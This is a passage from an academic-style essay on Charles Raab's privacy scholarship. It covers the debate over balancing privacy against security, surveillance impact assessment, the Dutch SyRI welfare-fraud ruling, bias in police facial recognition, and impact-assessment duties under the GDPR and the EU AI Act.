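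David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote the other report, *A Question of Trust*. In its chapter *Privacy*, he compared intrusions to environmental damage, which may be hard to detect in any one case but serious as it accumulates. The comparison suggests a weakness in balancing that Raab's evidence did not mention. If officials weigh each new measure separately, each may look harmless next to a terrorist attack, but together the measures can add up to a level of surveillance that nobody chose. Anderson still used the word "balance", mostly to describe how courts apply proportionality. Raab did not object, and credited him with clearly understanding that privacy matters beyond the individual.

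The government's draft bill of November 2015 drew heavily on Anderson's report. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2016) called the bill "a missed opportunity" because it left the agencies' powers scattered across several laws. The Investigatory Powers Act, passed in November 2016, kept bulk interception and required judicial commissioners to approve most warrants that ministers issued. It also required public authorities deciding on warrants to have regard to "the public interest in the protection of privacy", alongside considerations such as national security. That wording is close to what Raab had asked for, although this doesn't show that his evidence was the cause.

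### When privacy harms the common good

The American sociologist Amitai Etzioni held that societies can have too much privacy. In *The Limits of Privacy* (1999), he contrasted rights and self-interest with responsibilities to the common good, and warned that neglecting these responsibilities damages public safety. He later called basic security "the paramount human good", on which all other political goods depend. Omand made a similar point to the Committee. Like Raab, he thought "balance" a problematic word, but his reason was that an insecure state can't protect anyone's rights. He objected to the metaphor, yet he supported bulk access to internet traffic.

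The philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *Privacy Versus Security* (2007), drew on Etzioni to argue that privacy must yield whenever it directly conflicts with the most important security interests. In one of his examples, a psychologist knows that disclosing a patient's secret is necessary to prevent a murder. Raab's position would allow the disclosure, because he accepts that security can override privacy. But he replies to Etzioni that the claims of security "must be argued" and "not merely asserted". He adds that people under authoritarian governments are heavily surveilled but have neither privacy nor personal security.

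Himma's own discussion supports Raab on this point. Himma doubted that letting police inspect library records under the USA PATRIOT Act made anyone safer, because he thought terrorists were too careful to use borrowed books for research. If he was right, privacy and security did not conflict in this case, and the priority of security could not justify the power. Even someone who ranks security first must therefore show that a particular measure works, and this requirement covers most of what Raab wanted the Committee to ask.

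Raab's reply is weaker on Etzioni's claim that privacy has social costs. If protecting one person's privacy benefits society, protecting a child abuser's privacy harms it, and a full account of the public interest has to include both effects. In his evidence, Raab describes the benefits at length but says little about the costs.

### Proportionality and weighing

Raab relies on necessity and proportionality, and proportionality looks a lot like balancing. The Intelligence and Security Committee explained that, under the legal test, an intrusion must have a lawful purpose, be necessary for that purpose, and go no further than the purpose justifies.

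It is often possible to judge whether a measure is necessary without measuring privacy and security in a common unit. Suppose an agency can read either a suspect's messages alone or those of his forty contacts as well. If both options would uncover the same plot, reading the contacts' messages is unnecessary. But if reading them would raise the chance of finding an accomplice from 60% to 65%, somebody has to decide whether five percentage points are worth the privacy of forty people, most of them presumably innocent.

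Raab does not deny that somebody must decide. But he pointed out that courts publish their reasoning, so others can dispute how the judges weighed the case, and he wondered how the agencies could do anything similar in secret. The Committee's report illustrates the difficulty. The Committee wrote in its report that GCHQ's case studies demonstrated the value of bulk interception, but the public version replaces the three examples with asterisks.

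The objection still succeeds against part of his argument. If the lack of a common metric ruled out balancing, it would also rule out proportionality, whether judges or ministers applied it. Raab also accuses those who ignore privacy's collective value of putting "a thumb on the 'balancing' scale", which makes sense only if privacy and security can be weighed against each other. His points about who decides, and whether anyone can challenge the decision, don't have this problem. Obama's review group set a further limit on balancing by listing purposes of surveillance that it could never justify, such as punishing political enemies or suppressing dissent.

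### When the social benefit is small

*The Public Utility of Individual Privacy* (2017) also argues that treating privacy as a purely individual right sets it "up to fail", and asks what interest one person has in another's privacy. Sometimes that interest may be very small. Reading a reporter's notes on official corruption could damage public debate, while secretly reading a diary that a retired man keeps about his marriage and shows to no one might affect nobody else. If privacy's social benefit justifies the right, the diary deserves less protection than the notes, even if its owner would mind the intrusion more.

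Raab avoids this conclusion because he adds privacy's social value to the fundamental individual right rather than replacing it. He also borrows the idea of a "constitutive public good", one that is an essential part of society itself, from the criminologist Ian Loader and the legal scholar Neil Walker. On this view, nobody has to show that a particular diary helps democracy, just as nobody has to show that a particular vote changed an election. This reply works well against a general power to read diaries, which would affect everyone who keeps one or might have kept one. It helps the retired man less if an agency wants to read only his diary. He keeps the individual right he had under the conventional privacy paradigm, but he has to set it against everyone else's security, and Raab himself complained that privacy usually loses when the two are weighed.

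## From risks to one person to effects on groups: surveillance, data ethics and AI (2006–2026)

When Raab told the Intelligence and Security Committee what overseers should ask about surveillance, he had been working for several years on a procedure that would make organisations ask themselves such questions before they installed a camera network or linked two databases. The proposal goes back at least to *A Report on the Surveillance Society* (2006), which Raab wrote with Ball, Lyon and two others for Britain's Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator. All five signed the report jointly, so it is not certain that Raab wrote any particular passage, but the part on regulation sets out Regan's three values and cites Raab's 1999 essay on balancing.

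### Social sorting

Ball and colleagues defined surveillance as any purposeful, routine and systematic attention to personal details for reasons such as control, entitlement or protection. That covers a supermarket loyalty card as well as a police watch list. They worried most about social sorting, the use of personal data to put people into categories that organisations then treat differently.

A retailer, for example, may use credit records to find neighbourhoods with profitable customers and open its shops there. People in a poorer district then end up a long way from a supermarket, even if the retailer leaks no one's file and gets every fact right.

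Individual remedies can also work better for some groups than others. Ball and colleagues noted that white Americans delayed by airport watch lists could sometimes avoid the problem by slightly changing the name on their booking. This was much harder for travellers whose names seemed Arab or Muslim.

Jonathan Bamford of the Information Commissioner's Office gave Out-Law News the example of the best-behaved child in a class, whom officials treat as a future troublemaker because of a profile based on the child's relatives. Correcting the child's own record would not help, because the record is accurate. Any mistake is in the decision to judge children by their families. Ball and colleagues complained that such decisions often amount to policy made without democratic debate.

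### From privacy to surveillance impact assessment

Some organisations already carried out privacy impact assessments. Before introducing a system, they described how it would use personal information, looked for risks to the people concerned, and changed the design to reduce those risks. Ball and colleagues proposed widening this procedure into a surveillance impact assessment, which would also examine effects on society and on interests other than privacy. They pointed out that governments had already learned to assess the environmental effects of transport and housing projects.

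They took some of the questions from the sociologist Gary Marx. Does the technique cause unwarranted physical or psychological harm? Does it serve the community, the people under surveillance, or only whoever collects the data? If it is very costly, what would happen if nobody used it? A privacy assessment can easily miss the last question because it usually starts after somebody has decided to build the system.

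Raab and Wright (2012), in *Surveillance*, developed the idea with four nested assessments. The innermost covers one person's privacy. The second adds that person's relationships, position and freedoms, the third adds groups and categories of people, and the outermost adds society and the political system. An assessor therefore begins with the individual, as the conventional privacy paradigm does, but must also carry out the three wider assessments.

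In *Privacy principles, risks and harms*, Wright and Raab (2014) objected that European policy had reduced privacy to data protection. They distinguished seven types of privacy: privacy of the person, behaviour, communication, data and images, location, thoughts and feelings, and association. They also added nine principles to eleven established ones for handling personal data. The additions include rights to anonymity, to meet other people without surveillance, and not to have to pay for privacy. One table matches the principles to the types of privacy, and another gives an example of what could go wrong under each principle. Assessors can turn these examples into questions about the system they are assessing.

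A police force might want to film demonstrations from a drone flying too high to identify anyone. If the film contains no personal data, an assessment limited to data protection would have little to examine. An assessor using Wright and Raab's approach would notice that the drone affects privacy of behaviour and of association, look up the right to assemble without surveillance, and ask whether the drone might make people stay at home. The force might then decide to count the crowd some other way. A full surveillance impact assessment would also cover whether the drone follows some groups' marches more than others', and how regular filming affects protest in general.

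The 2014 tables are less suited to these last questions. Wright and Raab wanted to cover harm to groups and society, but they sorted their examples into risks of injustice, risks to personal control and risks to dignity, nearly all of which happen to a single person. They listed social sorting as a threat to someone's individuality. An assessor could answer every question drawn from the tables without comparing two neighbourhoods. Wright and Raab called the tables "indicative" and based them on desk research, so they may have expected others to fill this gap.

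### Who carries out the assessment

Another difficulty is that the organisation proposing a system usually carries out the assessment itself. Ball and colleagues thought this was desirable, because staff tend to ignore an assessment that outsiders impose on them. They also described a privacy impact assessment as a way to make data processing safer rather than to stop it. Raab and Wright accepted that an organisation might abandon a project with faults that could not be fixed, but only in an extreme case.

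This may be necessary to get organisations to cooperate, but it is hard to reconcile with Raab's wish to make the agencies justify surveillance. Wright and Raab asked whether a surveillance system should be presumed safe until someone proves it dangerous, or the reverse. An assessor who works for the system's owner and can't easily say no will tend to presume it safe. Publishing the assessment would help, as Ball and colleagues suggested, because outsiders could then point out what the owner had left out.

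The British regulator did not adopt the broader approach. Its 2009 handbook had listed four types of privacy. In 2013 Wright, Wadhwa and colleagues, including Raab, reported to the regulator on privacy impact assessment and risk management. But its 2014 code of practice recognised only two types, information privacy and physical privacy.

The European research project SAPIENT put surveillance impact assessment into practice, though Raab did not co-write its guide or main article. In *Developing and testing a surveillance impact assessment methodology*, Wright, Friedewald and Gellert (2015) reported trying their version on four surveillance projects, as far as they knew the first such test on real cases. The results led them to produce a shorter version. *A guide to surveillance impact assessment*, by Wright, Kroener and colleagues, says the full process was unsuitable for small companies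 and research projects. This is a serious limit because a small company can sell software used to watch a great many people.

### When every system passes

Even a thorough assessment can miss the combined effect of several systems. Suppose a city installs cameras at bus stops, then number-plate readers, then a travel card that passengers must register in their own names. Assessors compare each new system with the city as it already is, and find that it adds only a little surveillance. Together, these systems let the city reconstruct most of its residents' journeys, although nobody proposed or assessed this. David Anderson had compared this kind of cumulative harm to environmental damage.

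The SAPIENT researchers recognised that operators were increasingly linking surveillance technologies into larger systems. An assessor can include planned links, but it is much harder to anticipate a link that another agency will want in five years.

*On the Introduction of a Surveillance Calculus in Germany* (Roßnagel, Bile and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that legislators constantly extend the state's surveillance powers. The calculus it discusses would consider the total burden of surveillance rather than one power at a time. A literal total would need a common unit, and one of Raab's objections to balancing privacy against security was that no such unit exists. But without calculating a total, a parliament could usefully list every power that lets officials follow people's movements and ask which it would repeal if it created another.

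### The turn to ethics

By the late 2010s, companies and governments were talking about data ethics as well as data protection. In *Revisiting The Governance of Privacy*, Bennett and Raab (2018) found that the main tools of regulation had hardly changed since their book, but the reasons people gave for them had. Accountability, ethics, risk and the social value of privacy had become more prominent. They also noticed that organisations increasingly made decisions about individuals by inference from the groups they seemed to belong to.

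Bennett and Raab were not sure that much of this affected practice. They mentioned new British ethics groups for government biometrics, digital policing and data science, but wondered whether ethics was only a fashion. Under one industry-backed framework, companies were to define the benefits of their data analysis and weigh them against the risks, which brings back balancing and leaves it to the company. Bennett and Raab thought the idea that privacy has social value was well established among scholars, but doubted that it had much influence on lawmakers and regulators.

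Two years later there were many more such frameworks, now often about artificial intelligence. In *Information Privacy, Impact Assessment, and the Place of Ethics*, Raab (2020) described a "flourishing but confusing debate" and a "rush to define principles". He reviewed the frameworks and then turned to ethical and social impact assessments, including assessments of algorithms. This fits his earlier work. A company can endorse fairness without changing anything, but an assessment at least requires it to say what a particular system will do and whom it will affect.

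### A welfare-fraud system in court

In February 2020, a month before Raab finished that article, a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and related offences. SyRI combined government records, such as those on work, tax, housing, benefits and debts, and used a secret risk model to pick addresses to investigate. The authorities had used it only in what they regarded as problem districts, including two poor neighbourhoods of Rotterdam. They did not tell residents individually that their records had been searched.

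A surveillance impact assessment of SyRI would have started with the choice of districts. If investigators search only poor neighbourhoods, they will find fraud only there, however accurate the model is. The findings may then seem to justify searching there again. Civil rights organisations and a trade union federation took the state to court over SyRI.

The claimants won, but on the basis of an individual right. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but because the government would not disclose the model, neither the court nor the residents could check how it worked, and the law's safeguards did not make up for that. The judges mentioned the danger that SyRI would treat people as suspect because they were poor or had an immigrant background.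 They did not find that it had done so, but treated the danger as another reason the system needed to be open to checking.

The case supports Raab's concern with groups, but it also shows that the conventional right to privacy can do more than its critics sometimes suggest. The court asked whether the law struck a "fair balance" between fighting fraud and protecting private life, and found that it did not. The ruling leaves open whether the government could search the same districts with a published model and better safeguards. Raab's approach would still require the government to explain why it had chosen those districts.

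### Error rates in police facial recognition

British police can use facial recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. In a test published in December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory measured how often the software suggested a match for someone who was not in the database. At a low match threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

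The rate also differed widely between Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%). In 10,000 such searches for each group, the software would wrongly suggest a match for 4 white people, 40 Black men and 990 Black women. An assessor who compared only ethnic groups, or only men and women, would have missed how badly it performed for Black women. In their 1998 article, Raab and Bennett asked for risks to be broken down by social group, and here the breakdown needs to combine ethnicity and sex.

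Officers are supposed to check a suggested match before arresting anyone. Police can also raise the threshold for a match, which reduces errors but loses some correct matches. The *Guardian* reported that police chiefs had done this and then reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, which is a real loss to investigations. But Black women bear so much more of the risk of error than white people do that it makes little sense to describe the choice as one between the public's privacy and the public's security.

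British law already requires some attention to such differences. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The duty to check came from equality law, but the court also found fault with the force's data protection assessment.

### What European law now requires

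The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment when using personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The data user must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. Those risks can include discrimination, so a careful assessor may well consider effects on groups. But Bennett and Raab observed that the regulation does not treat the data subject as a member of a group with shared privacy interests, and that it mentions "social disadvantage" only once, in its introductory recitals.

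Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit, requiring certain users of high-risk AI systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using them. They must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, and the specific harms each might suffer. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027.

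| | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 | Surveillance impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk use of personal data | Certain uses of high-risk AI | Any surveillance system |
| Risks considered | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | Harms to affected people and groups | Effects on individuals, groups and society |
| Legal status | In force | Applies from December 2027 | Voluntary |

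Article 27 comes closer than the GDPR to what Raab and Wright proposed, though this doesn't show that they influenced it. A Dutch agency that used AI to decide whose benefits to stop would probably have to name the groups at risk. It would not have to assess the effect on democratic life, or consider how its system adds to the surveillance claimants already face. Organisations that use these systems still assess themselves, although they must notify a regulator of the results. The Act does not apply to British police forces.

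### Group privacy and collective consent

In Raab's account, individuals hold the right to privacy, and society has its own reasons to protect it. His concern with groups therefore differs from the theory of group privacy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, for example, has argued that a group can hold a right to privacy over and above the rights of its members. Raab's argument does not require this, because a system can harm a group by treating its members worse, whether or not the group has rights.

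Raab comes close to the other view in places. Wright and Raab include group privacy under privacy of association, and Bennett and Raab write of "collective privacy interests" that people might defend as such. But these remarks don't amount to a theory of what a group is or who may speak for it. Such a theory would have to deal with groups that exist only in a database. For example, a lender's software might group together people who shop late at night and pay their bills on the last possible day. These people don't know each other and can't find out that they are a group, so they can hardly exercise a right together. A regulator could still compare how the lender treats them with how it treats everyone else.

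Another proposal is collective consent, in which a body such as a trade union or a tenants' association would accept or refuse a use of data on behalf of all its members. This would spare people many separate decisions. In the example of the three delivery drivers, a union could have protected Carl by refusing access to everyone's medical records.

But a majority can also agree to something that mainly harms a minority. Suppose the tenants of a 500-flat estate vote by 450 to 50 to let the landlord search their records for benefit fraud, and only the 50 who voted against it claim benefits. An assessment of the kind Raab proposed would cover the search's effects on those 50 households, whatever the result of the vote. Raab also keeps privacy as an individual right, so each of those tenants could still object.
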